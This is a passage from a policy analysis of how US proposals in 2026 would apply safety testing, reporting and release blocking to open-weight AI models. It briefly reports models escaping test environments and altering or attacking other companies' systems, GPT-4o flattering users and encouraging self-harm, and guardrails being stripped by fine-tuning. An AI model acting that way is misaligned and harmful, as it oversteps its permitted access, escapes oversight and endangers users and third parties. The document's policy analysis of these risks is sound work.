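Others apply similar reasoning to particular dangers. The Wilson Center's *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI* argues that the hard part of making a biological or chemical weapon is getting the skills, equipment and materials, so governments should control those, for instance by screening orders for synthetic DNA. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) criticizes Washington for considering trade restrictions and sanctions in response to Kimi when, by the government's own account, the misconduct was fraudulent access to American models and chip smuggling. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*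 favors pressing for action in advance only where waiting for the first warning would be too late. In its view, the risk of a superintelligent AI taking over meets that condition, but the risk of criminals using open models to hack people doesn't.

These arguments work best where there is somebody between the developer and the harm. A hospital that uses an open model has staff, records and a regulator. A criminal who runs the weights at home is both the product builder and the user, and will not add an approval step or keep a log. The law can still punish him afterwards if he is caught. Society can also learn from an early attack that a type of model is dangerous, but by then the model that helped with the attack is already public. The developer's decision to publish may therefore be the last point where a safeguard could have worked, as Buytaert acknowledges for catastrophic harm.

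His principle also doesn't lead to an exemption from testing. He includes testing among the duties he would place on model creators, and his first question is hard to answer without it. If nobody has to test a model before publication, a government will rarely have the clear evidence he asks for in time to use it.

The same disagreement arises over the voluntary federal review, which covers only closed models, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Trump’s AI exemption isn’t an oversight gap. It’s a national security masterstroke* defends that choice. It notes that the worst recent incidents involved closed models, whose developers control the safeguards and the machines the models run on, and argues that these incidents give no reason to send every downloadable model through a "federal review queue". Another contributor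 to the Washington Examiner would accept a duty to disclose serious security incidents but rejects outright both a requirement for federal permission to publish weights and indefinite liability for what strangers later build with them. Some opponents add that requiring permission would violate free speech.

An article in Tech Policy Press replies with the example of Meta's Muse Spark. During security testing, the closed version 1.1 got onto the internet through an outside tester's mistake and altered another company's internal systems. Meta disclosed this on 5 August, almost four weeks after releasing the model through its public API. At the time, Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, 1.2. The article argues that publishing the weights is no reason to excuse version 1.2 from the tests that version 1.1 needed. Meta would control both versions equally well until publication.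 The arguments against a ban or a licence may be sound, but they are not a reason to skip those tests.

### Losing ground to Chinese models

Opponents also argue that American restrictions would move users to Chinese models. The contributor to the Washington Examiner expects countries that want AI under their own control to build on Chinese technology if Washington restricts American open models. Mark Dalton makes a similar case in the R Street Institute's *Model Panic* (2026). In the subtitle, he blames fear of open-source AI for ceding ground to China.

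Chinese models are popular. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, one of the first signatories of the letter, reports that 80 percent of developers who build with open-source AI tools use Chinese ones. It also cites a study it carried out with OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models. In that study, open Chinese models accounted for as much as 30 percent of all AI use in some weeks of 2025, though OpenRouter's customers may not be typical. A Brookings article argues that people everywhere will adopt the best models regardless of origin, and that the United States should therefore compete by building better ones.

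The argument counts strongly against banning American open models, but less strongly against lighter duties. American developers of such models have had almost no safety duties so far, and Chinese developers took the lead anyway, mostly because their models were cheap and good. A modest testing duty might widen the gap somewhat, although there is little evidence of how much. The exemption from federal review may even help Chinese companies. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on technology, told Axios that leaving open models out of the framework could give them a "boost".

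A government can also apply the same test to imports. The proposal in Just Security would make access to the US market conditional on safety tests for all models, including Chinese ones. American developers would then face no disadvantage at home, but they might still face one in Brazil or Indonesia, where the US rule wouldn't apply to their Chinese competitors. Americans could also still download untested models from foreign sites.

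### Paying for safer American models

Some people would rather encourage safe open models than regulate unsafe ones. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) argues that developing safer open-weight models should become a national priority, because the alternative is to leave the world's open AI to China. The signatories of the July letter also ask for public investment in computing power and shared tools. Such support could improve safety without a new statute if agencies made testing a condition of funding. People could still publish and download less safe models, so the support would help only to the extent that people chose the safer ones.

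In the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026), Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer propose a bargain for the leading AI laboratories. These laboratories have asked Congress for a safe harbour that would protect them from antitrust liability when they cooperate.

- **Who qualifies.** Any laboratory that claims the safe harbour takes on the obligations that come with it. A company that doesn't want the protection, or has no use for it, owes nothing under the scheme.
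- **What it must do.** The laboratory commits to releasing capable open-weight versions of its models on a predictable schedule. Each release has to pass an independent risk evaluation first.
- **What it is shielded from.** The protection covers antitrust liability for cooperating with other laboratories on safety and against the theft and distillation of their models. It does not excuse anyone from safety rules.

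American open releases are occasional and voluntary, so developers can't plan around the next one. The proposal addresses this problem, which it describes as a main reason for the popularity of Chinese models. It also predicts lower prices, because any company with servers can host a model whose weights are public, and competition among hosts pushes the price towards the cost of the computing.

Laboratories will accept the bargain only if they need the safe harbour, and they may not need it. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports that most of the antitrust experts it asked about safety cooperation opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. The administration dismissed a broader request from the companies as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The schedule can also conflict with the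 evaluation. If a model fails, either the laboratory misses a release that others have planned for, or the evaluators come under pressure to pass it. The scheme would change nothing directly for smaller developers, including the example company, but it does show that some of the strongest supporters of American open models would accept an independent test before release.

### NTIA's cautious version

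In 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, made a cautious case against immediate restrictions. The Biden administration had asked it to consider policy for powerful models with widely available weights. In its *Recommendations*, NTIA found too little evidence either to justify restrictions at that time or to rule them out for the future. It warned that a ban would make the missing evidence harder to gather, because researchers would lose access to the models they needed to study.

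NTIA wanted the government to use the time to collect evidence on what open and closed models could do. For each risk, officials would choose indicators, a threshold for each indicator and a set of possible responses. They would then compare the evidence with the thresholds and decide whether to act if a model or class of models crossed one. The possible responses ranged from controls on dangerous materials to licences for publishing weights, although NTIA noted that restrictions on weights would need constitutional analysis and much international agreement. The agency admitted that the government did not yet have the capacity to do most of this.

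Only parts of the plan seem to exist. According to PPC Land, President Trump abolished the previous administration's pre-release safety review in January 2025. The voluntary review he set up in June 2026 excludes open models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation does test some open models, including DeepSeek's models and Kimi K3, but it is unclear whether any agency set the planned thresholds for acting on such results. In July 2026, Axios reported that US models still had no detailed safety standards and that the administration was working them out.

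The larger problem with a policy of waiting is that it may leave officials too little time to act. NTIA called the lag between closed and open models the "policymaking runway", because closed models show officials what open ones will soon be able to do. Hedlin cites a July 2026 estimate by Britain's AI Security Institute that leading open models were only four to seven months behind in hacking ability. Legislatures rarely work that fast, and a law can take a year or more to apply once passed, as Illinois's will. If officials wait for a closed model to cross a threshold before seeking the power to act, an open model will probably have matched it before they get that power.

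NTIA noted that restrictions work best before an ability appears in any open model, because removing it afterwards may be impossible. It therefore recommended that the government start by defining which models should be tested before their developers publish the weights.

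## The case for one safety test for open and closed models alike

People who want a single test think a developer's duties should depend on what its model can do, however it releases the model. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, the developer should have to find that out before release, whether people will use it through an app or download the weights. The developer of a harmless model should have few or no duties in either case. Anthropic is the best-known supporter of this view. Members of Congress have also proposed several bills to require testing of powerful models, although most of the bills seem to leave out smaller developers.

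One argument for a single test is that separate rules could distort developers' incentives. If the law exempted open releases, a developer could avoid testing by publishing its weights, the one form of release it can't reverse. A law that burdened only open releases would give developers a reason to keep even harmless models closed.

### Amodei's post of July 2026

On 27 July 2026, three days after Nvidia's open letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a post explaining where he agreed and disagreed with it. He calls open-weight models without dangerous abilities "a public good". He opposes banning US businesses from using Chinese ones, because the people who would misuse a model are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He says a ban would protect American AI companies from competition and do nothing about misuse.

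Amodei worries most that an authoritarian government will build more powerful models than the United States has, and he thinks it makes no difference whether those models are open. He would respond with controls on chips and a crackdown on large-scale distillation. He also worries that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models will act against their developers' intentions, and he accepts that open models may carry more of this risk. To address it, he would require all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, to be tested before release.

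He wants the tests to measure how much extra risk an open release carries, so that nobody has to assume it. He is particularly worried about biology. A capable model might let someone quickly turn a pandemic virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while a defence would take years even in the best case. He also thinks new training methods might make open models safer, and he wants to test whether they do.

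Amodei is too optimistic about open models when he describes mandatory testing as "close to a consensus". He cites the Trump administration's recent moves towards testing, but *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reports that the administration's voluntary review exempts American open-weight models.

### Who Anthropic's framework would cover

The post doesn't define "sufficiently capable". Anthropic (2026) had proposed thresholds a month earlier in its *Advanced AI Framework*, a set of recommendations written mainly for the US federal government. A developer would have duties only if it met two conditions:

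- It develops models that take more than 10^25 FLOP to train.
- It earns more than $500 million a year from AI, adjusted for inflation, or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

The compute threshold in Anthropic's framework is a tenth of California's and the same as the EU's threshold for systemic risk. But the EU has no condition on company size, so a small company that trained a model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP would have safety duties in Europe but not under the framework.

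The example company, with $40 million in revenue and a model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, meets neither condition. Amazon easily meets the size condition, so the framework would cover Ergo if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Reflection AI might qualify through its spending on computing power.

The framework is therefore narrower than Amodei's "all sufficiently capable models". A medium-sized company could publish a dangerous model without having any obligations under the framework. Anthropic partly anticipates this, noting that the compute needed to train a dangerous model may fall over time and that a threshold based on capabilities may then make sense. Such a threshold could bring smaller developers under the rules. For illustration, if a dangerous ability takes 4 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026 and the compute needed halves every year, it will take 5 × 10^24 in 2029, which is what the example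 company has already used on one model.

A capability threshold wouldn't be enough by itself, however. If Congress replaced the compute condition with a capability test but kept the size condition, the example company would still be exempt. The framework doesn't address whether the size condition should go too, but its reasoning suggests that it should. Anthropic justifies the size condition by the resources currently needed to train a potentially dangerous model, and that justification no longer holds once a company with $40 million in revenue can train one.

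The framework also calls for a government agency to review the criteria at least once a year. It doesn't specify whether the agency could change them without going back to Congress.

### Testing and public reports

In *Supporting Openness & Safety*, Slater (2026) criticizes safety proposals for often assuming that one company develops a product, controls its distribution and can govern what happens afterwards. Anthropic's framework mostly assumes this too. Some of its duties would still work well for downloadable weights, but others would need rewriting.

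The best rule would require developers to test for four risks and publish a summary of the results. The risks are biological weapons, offensive hacking, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could make the other three worse. A developer that plans to publish its weights can run the same tests as any other, as long as it runs them before releasing the weights.

The same results can have different consequences for open and closed models, though. Under the framework, an agency could act if a model poses a significant risk of catastrophe "as deployed", even with its active safeguards. Suppose two models are equally good at helping with a biological weapon once their safeguards are off. The closed model's developer can filter out such requests and watch for suspicious accounts, so its model might pass. Anyone who downloads the open model can leave out the filter, so that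 model might fail.

The framework also says that the agency should hold models "of equivalent capabilities to the same standards". If this means judging capabilities alone, the closed developer gets no credit for its filter. If it means judging the risk that remains after safeguards, an open model has to be less capable than a closed one to pass. The rest of the framework fits the second reading better. On that reading, Anthropic's position is closer to that of people who want stricter duties for open releases than the phrase "open and closed" suggests.

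A useful test of an open model would also include fine-tuning, because some users will retrain it. An evaluator could spend a modest sum trying to remove the model's refusals and strengthen its dangerous skills, then test the retrained model. The framework doesn't explicitly require this.

Developers would also have to publish several documents, including a safety framework and system cards. The safety framework explains how the company assesses risks and decides whether to release a model, and names the officer responsible. The company would certify every year that it had followed the framework, and could pay penalties for a material misrepresentation. A system card reports one model's abilities and test results. A new card is due when a model is materially more capable than the developer's earlier ones, or is released with materially weaker safeguards than an earlier model of similar ability.

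The rule about weaker safeguards suits open releases well. It would probably have required Moonshot to issue a new card when it published the Kimi K3.1 Pro weights, even if the model hadn't changed since launch, because the company can't monitor downloaded copies.

Developers would also have to write a risk report every six months, covering every model they "serve" to outsiders. This rule fits open models badly. A company that publishes weights but runs no service could argue that it serves nothing, and so leave out a model that thousands of people still use. If publishing counts as serving, the company might have to reassess its old models forever. Some reassessment is worthwhile, since better tools and fine-tuning methods can make an old model more dangerous. A law could require it for a fixed period, such as two years after publication.

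### Outside evaluators and incident reports

Anthropic would require each covered developer to hire at least one qualified evaluator with no financial interest in the company. The evaluator would see the unredacted risk report, examine the most capable models and publish a review, including any disagreement with the developer's conclusions. Companies might seek out the least demanding evaluators, so Anthropic suggests that government agencies rate the evaluators and perhaps assign highly rated ones at random.

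The evaluator has to finish testing an open model before publication, while the developer can still fix a serious flaw for everyone. The framework says only that developers should engage evaluators "regularly", which doesn't guarantee that testing will finish in time.

A small developer might also struggle to find an evaluator. Anthropic concedes that a mature system of independent evaluation doesn't exist yet, and the largest laboratories would probably book the best evaluators first. The framework suggests public or pooled funding for evaluators, and government testing that could eventually replace them. Either would help a company like the one in the example if a capability threshold ever brought it under the rules.

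Incident reporting would need more changes. The deadline is the same as California's, 15 days after the developer discovers the incident, and has the same weakness when the model runs on other people's machines. The definition of an incident causes further trouble:

- **Stolen weights.** This means nothing once the weights are public.
- **Unauthorised and malicious changes to the weights.** The example company's Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone alter the model, so someone who trains away its refusals arguably has authorisation. A developer whose licence forbids harmful uses might have to report every such copy it hears about. The more careful licence would bring more paperwork.
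- **A model that deceives its developer to escape the developer's controls.** A copy on a stranger's computer isn't under those controls.
- **Catastrophic harm, or a loss of control that kills or injures someone.** These apply equally well to open models, but somebody has to trace the harm to the model and tell the developer.

The framework requires only developers to report incidents. A better rule for open models might also require reports from the businesses that run them, since those businesses are more likely to see an incident.

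The security duties would mostly end when the weights are published. Anthropic also wants developers to monitor for distillation, but nobody can detect it when it happens on a private copy.

### Blocking and recalling a model

The framework lists several options for stopping dangerous models but does not choose one. In the most detailed option, an agency reviews what developers and evaluators have published. It can act if a required document or evaluation is missing, if the evaluator was unqualified or lacked time or access, or if the evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe. It could fine the developer, forbid it to release further covered models until it corrects the problem, or, in extreme cases, order it to restrict a model already in use. To prevent abuse, Congress could require the agency to seek any of these remedies in court.

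Fines would work against an open developer that has money, and a ban on further releases would work against one that plans more. Restricting a model already in use mostly wouldn't work.

In 2026, the White House used export control law to order Anthropic to cut off foreign users from its closed models Mythos and Fable 5. According to American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, Anthropic withdrew the models from all users to avoid violating the order. If officials decided that Amazon's Ergo was equally dangerous, a similar order wouldn't reach the copies people had already downloaded.

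A House "kill switch" bill would authorise the government to shut down or restrict risky models. Its sponsors unveiled it in July after OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). The bill has the same limit, because officials would have to find and shut down every copy of an open-weight model.

The government therefore needs to use its power before publication. Anthropic's process gives it little chance to do so, because the agency works from documents that a developer may publish on the same day as the weights. The simplest fix is to make developers wait, perhaps 30 days, between submitting their test results and publishing the weights. They could sell access through their own servers in the meantime. Moonshot waited 11 days between offering Kimi K3.1 Pro and publishing it, so the rule might delay publication by a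 few weeks. This would be a small extra duty for open releases, and it would apply only to the irreversible step of publishing the weights.

### MacCarthy's answers to two objections

MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, argues that the industry campaign against a ban "overshot its mark". MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, agrees that banning open models as a category would be a terrible idea. But he sees publishing the weights, as with Meta's Muse Spark, as a separate business decision that doesn't exempt anyone from testing. He wants Congress to make the government's risk review permanent and mandatory, and to include open models explicitly. He notes that Kimi K3 also escaped from a test environment, according to cybersecurity researchers, although it didn't break into anyone else's systems.

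He answers the objection that safety rules for open models are pointless because people can strip out the safeguards, sometimes in minutes. In his example, Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI asked a Chinese open-weight model without its guardrails how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic, and the model answered. This shows that the model no longer refused such requests, but not that its answer would have worked.

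MacCarthy replies that people can also defeat a closed model's safeguards, through fine-tuning or distillation, and that nobody treats this as a reason to leave the safeguards out. The comparison is weak, because a closed developer controls fine-tuning on its own servers and can refuse a suspicious job. A better answer is that if safeguards come off in minutes, an evaluator can remove them too, test the model, and show the government how dangerous it would be in the hands of someone who did the same. The ease of removal is a good reason to distrust a developer's safeguards, but it makes testing more useful.

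The other objection is that nobody can enforce a ban on a model that fails the test. MacCarthy thinks reviews would have no force without such bans. He compares them with laws on guns and child pornography, which governments keep even though some people break them. Most people would get a banned model from a site such as Hugging Face or run it on a cloud service from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and a US ban can cover all of these. Ordinary companies and users would largely avoid a model available only on the dark web.

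This is convincing about casual misuse. It is less reassuring about a capable group planning a biological attack, which needs only one copy of a model and can make more for free, as it couldn't with guns. MacCarthy's argument is therefore strongest for testing an American developer's model before publication, when the government doesn't yet have to chase copies. He considers developers and servers outside US jurisdiction the real enforcement problem, and wants the United States to cooperate with China on it.

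### The bills before Congress

The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and its members will have to reintroduce any bill they haven't passed by then.

#### The Great American AI Act and the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act as a discussion draft on 4 June 2026. According to LawAI, Trahan supported it partly because of the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a 269-page text that would override state laws on AI development for three years. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warns that the draft could displace the laws in California, New York and Illinois. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, its duties for frontier developers and large frontier developers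 largely follow the state laws, but it would also require developers to report some incidents in which nobody was harmed. If the draft also uses the state laws' threshold of 10^26 operations, the example company would have no duties under it.

Obernolte and several colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, on 23 July. It would require model cards, risk frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with duties that vary by developer size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Obernolte said it focuses on "the largest developers and most advanced models", so it almost certainly excludes the example company. Trahan has since released a revised version without Obernolte as a formal sponsor.

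#### The Senate's duty of care

In September, senators were discussing a duty of care that would require AI developers to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. The commerce secretary could ask a company for proof that it was doing so (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). The negotiators also wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models and override state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Separately, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI bill (Solender, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026).

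A duty of care could suit both kinds of release, because what counts as reasonable care can depend on the circumstances. A closed developer might have to watch for abuse, while an open one might have to test more thoroughly before publishing. The drawback is that a small developer might not know what was reasonable until a court or an agency told it. The talks were about the largest companies, so the example company would probably be exempt, but a duty worded this way would be easy to extend.

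#### Anthropic's draft bill

Politico revealed on 16 October that Anthropic had been privately showing lawmakers a draft bill (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports*, 2026). The bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm on the scale set in California's law (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage). The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Independent evaluators, whom the laboratories could pay, would have 72 hours after completing an assessment to report such a risk to the Commerce Department. The department could then ask a judge to block the release (Neely, *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks*, 2026).

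The word "imminent" would cause particular trouble with open weights. When a developer publishes a model, nobody may be planning an attack with it, but someone might fine-tune it and use it for one eight months later. A judge could reasonably find before publication that the risk wasn't imminent, and by the time it was, an order would come too late. The June framework's broader test, a "significant risk" of catastrophic harm, would work better.

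Anthropic says the bill represents the framework's proposals. If the bill keeps the framework's thresholds, the example company is exempt. After criticism from safety advocates, Anthropic said it would revise the bill (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

#### The SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act

Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November. The act would require frontier laboratories to produce safety frameworks and report incidents, and would create civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models. Jacobs called it "a floor – not a ceiling", so states could go further (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The sponsors released a discussion draft on 2 December,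 according to Targeted News Service.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the SAFE draft with Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act and with the MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff had just introduced. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. MONITOR would require approval before a developer released an advanced model. FRONTIER would set no binding federal safety standards. SAFE would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before anyone used them, even internally. For open-weight models, testing before use has an advantage over evaluation after release.

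Critics say that the SAFE AI Act would require a licence to publish weights and make developers liable for altered versions. On Hashim and colleagues' account, the first claim is roughly right in effect for the developers the Act covers. Unlike MONITOR, the draft doesn't set up a formal licensing system, but a model would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block its release. A blocked developer would be in much the same position as one refused a licence.

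The claim about altered versions remains unconfirmed. Hashim and colleagues describe liability for unintended actions that a developer's models take against third parties. That would cover an AI agent that broke into another company without being told to. It fits less well when a criminal deliberately uses an altered copy to break in. The hardest case is an altered agent that causes damage by itself. The original developer's liability would then depend on whether the law still treats the altered copy as its model. This could matter a great deal for a model with as many derivatives as Qwen.

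Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months, although the emergency power would start almost immediately. If open models stay three to six months behind closed ones, developers will have released open models as capable as today's best closed models long before the testing begins.

| Proposal in 2026 | Main effect on a covered open release | Does it cover the example company? |
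|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's framework, June | Testing, public reports and an outside evaluator, with options for blocking | No: below both thresholds |
| Great American AI Act, June draft | Duties close to those in the state laws | No, if it uses the states' compute threshold |
| FRONTIER Act, July | Audits and reports that depend on company size | Almost certainly not |
| Senate talks, September | Proof of reasonable steps, and a power to block | Probably not: the talks concerned the largest companies |
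| Anthropic's draft bill, October | A court can block the release if the risk is imminent | No, if it keeps the framework's thresholds |
| SAFE AI Act, November outline and December draft | Government testing and standards before release | Probably not: its sponsors describe rules for frontier laboratories |
| MONITOR Act, December | Government approval before release | Unconfirmed: it depends on how the bill defines an advanced model |

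### What Anthropic stands to gain

Masnick points out that Anthropic had refused to release any open-weight models when Amodei wrote his post, which adds to the suspicion that the company wants rules that hold back open competitors. Its proposals on distillation would also protect its business, because other developers have reason to copy its models.

The thresholds in the June framework don't fit this suspicion well, because they would cover Anthropic and leave out most small open developers. Amodei also opposed banning US businesses from using Chinese open models, though a ban would have removed some of his company's cheapest competitors.

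Safety advocates have nearly the opposite complaint about the October draft, that it requires too little of Anthropic. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and reads as though business interests had won. He thinks it could make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it is now. Neely argues more generally that a company writing its own rules tends to choose requirements it can meet.

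The test would most plausibly give Anthropic a commercial advantage through how it counts safeguards. If two models are equally dangerous without safeguards, Anthropic might be able to sell its own while a competitor couldn't publish the weights of the other. That difference is fair if Anthropic's filters and monitoring reduce the danger and its weights stay secret. The June framework warns that a model safe enough to deploy isn't safe if someone can steal it. A common test could therefore credit a closed developer's safeguards only if evaluators also find its weights well protected.

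## The case for stricter duties on open releases

Supporters of stricter duties think a developer should have to meet a higher safety standard if it plans to publish a model's weights. Because the developer can't monitor, repair or withdraw copies on other people's machines, it has to judge the danger correctly before release. The most detailed version of this position is a framework for open releases written in November 2026 by the safety organisation Concordia AI and Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes its own GLM models.

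### Why the margin should be wider

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 the company updated its closed model GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month.

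Publishing a model's weights also makes misuse harder to prevent. Suppose, for illustration, that a closed developer's filters and account checks stop nine out of ten attempts to get help with a serious crime. Anyone who downloads the same model can switch those protections off, so all ten attempts get through. For an open model to carry no more risk than the closed one, it would have to be useful in only a tenth as many attempts. The difference in risk is smaller if the closed developer's safeguards are poor.

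A single test for open and closed models could already account for this by judging the risk that remains after safeguards, as Anthropic's framework seems to. Supporters of stricter duties also worry that an evaluator may miss an ability that somebody brings out months later with a better fine-tuning method. Unlike the developer of a closed model, the developer of an open one mostly can't respond to that discovery. Supporters would therefore allow an open release less estimated risk than a closed one, and require some precautions that a closed release doesn't need.

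### The framework by Concordia AI and Z.AI

Tse and colleagues started from a general framework that Concordia AI had written with the Shanghai AI Lab. They looked for steps that depend on the developer's control after release, such as limiting access or rolling back an update, and replaced them with steps that don't. The result has six stages:

1. **Risk identification.** The developer lists the ways people could misuse the model and the accidents it could cause. One possible accident is that a customer fine-tunes the model on harmless data and weakens its refusals without noticing.
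2. **Risk thresholds.** The developer decides how much risk is unacceptable.
3. **Risk analysis.** It tests the model, including copies altered as an attacker might alter them, and compares the results with what existing models and tools can do.
4. **Risk evaluation.** It places the model in a green, yellow or red zone, which determines how it may release the model.
5. **Risk mitigation.** It reduces the danger, mainly before publication, because few measures work afterwards.
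6. **Risk governance.** It assigns responsibility within the company, publishes documentation and works with the sites and businesses that distribute or adapt the model.

The thresholds come from the earlier framework. A red line marks an outcome that nobody should accept, and a yellow line is an early warning that the developer needs stronger precautions. The lines cover hacking, biological threats, large-scale manipulation and loss of control over AI. Tse and colleagues left loss of control out of their own list of risks because they found no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse.

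To decide how much margin an open release needs, the developer considers four things together:

- **Deployment environment** is where people run the model and under what oversight. An open model might run in a hospital with trained staff or on a home computer with no supervision.
- **Threat source** is whoever or whatever could cause the harm. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, skilled developers with a single server, professional teams that can fully retrain a model, and organisations with resources like the original developer's. These groups affect one another, since a professional team can strip out the safeguards and publish a copy that ordinary users simply download.
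- **Enabling capability** is what the model can do to make the harm possible. For an open model, this means what a well-resourced group could get out of it by fine-tuning, not how it behaves when first published.
- **Societal resilience** is how well a society can prevent and absorb the harm, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA. Open models can improve it by helping defenders.

A model crosses a threshold when the combined risk from its abilities, the settings in which it is used and the range of possible attackers exceeds what society can absorb. Publishing the weights adds more settings and more possible attackers, so an open model should count as crossing the threshold at a lower level of ability than a closed one. The developer would then start its most demanding tests earlier.

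Tse and colleagues don't say how much lower the level should be and give no formula for combining the four considerations, so two careful developers could reach quite different answers about the same model. That is tolerable in voluntary guidance, but a law would need to be more definite.

A developer can publish a green-zone model with ordinary documentation and a way for users to report problems. It should release a yellow-zone model in stages or give access only to vetted users. It should suspend the release of a red-zone model until a new assessment shows that the risk has fallen.

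The framework is voluntary and covers only models that approach or match the frontier in a risky field. For models well below the frontier, Tse and colleagues recommend a simplified evaluation and self-governance, to avoid burdening the rest of the open ecosystem. The example company's model would probably get this lighter treatment. But models are compared field by field, so one that trails the leaders overall could still be covered for its hacking ability.

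The weakness of this scope is that the frontier moves. A model that matches last year's leaders may count as far below the frontier today, even if those leaders were dangerous enough to need strict controls. Tse and colleagues partly recognise this problem. They warn that small increases in risk can add up over successive releases, and they ask developers to review their thresholds periodically.

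### How Z.AI released GLM-5.3

The framework's main practical example is Z.AI's own GLM-5.3. The company made it by fine-tuning GLM-5.2 instead of training a new model, and rewarded it for finding security flaws. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the model's score on ExploitBench, a test of writing working exploits, rose from 24.4 to 54.4 percent. Z.AI had not aimed for so large a gain. The model still scored well below the best closed models on that test and trailed several leaders in general knowledge.

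On 14 August 2026, Z.AI announced that it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested the model and strengthened its safeguards. During that time, selected security partners could use the model in controlled settings (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking...*, 2026). Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI said that, to his knowledge, no Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before (eWeek, *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*). Wagner's organisation later wrote the framework with Z.AI, so he is not a neutral observer.

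The delay gave some defenders a short head start. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, points out that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital can't. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, require organisations to register for their models with the strongest exploit skills, and have no planned end date for this requirement. Before it had finished testing, Z.AI also announced roughly when it would publish the weights. If a release date is fixed regardless of the results, a staged release does little more than give defenders notice.

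### Evidence before each step

Thinking Machines Lab, the American company founded by the former OpenAI executive Mira Murati, proposes that developers release a model in stages, choosing at each stage the most open option that the evidence supports. Its paper *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, published on 31 July 2026, describes a sequence that a developer can stop at any point. A small group first uses the model through a monitored interface, so that defenders can find and patch weaknesses. Vetted defenders can then fine-tune it on the developer's servers, and vetted researchers can examine its internal workings. The public gets monitored access next, and the weights are released last, if at all.

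Hosted fine-tuning is the most useful of these intermediate steps, because customers can adapt the model and the developer can still cut off their access. It is also a service that Thinking Machines sells, under the name Tinker. The company admits that it has not yet decided what evidence should justify moving to the next stage of its plan, or what should stop the process.

Thinking Machines skipped most of the public stages when it released its own first model, Inkling. The weights were already on Hugging Face when the company announced the model in July, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026), although outside testers had seen it earlier. But the company held back the weights of a smaller version until testing was complete.

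*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, argues that developers should publish advanced models only with credible evidence that they can control the risks. This standard puts more of the burden of proof on the developer than Buytaert's, which would require clear evidence of danger before a government blocks a release. When the evidence is unclear, only Buytaert's standard would allow publication.

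Most models would still be fully open under Özcan and colleagues' plan. For a model that exceeds the safety thresholds but has clear scientific value, credentialed researchers could apply to download the weights under security rules, much as they now apply for genetic data from UK Biobank. Others could experiment with the model in a sandbox, an isolated environment that doesn't give them the weights. Özcan and colleagues accept that some models may become too dangerous for any of these options. Letting researchers download weights also carries an obvious risk, because a single leak would make the model public.

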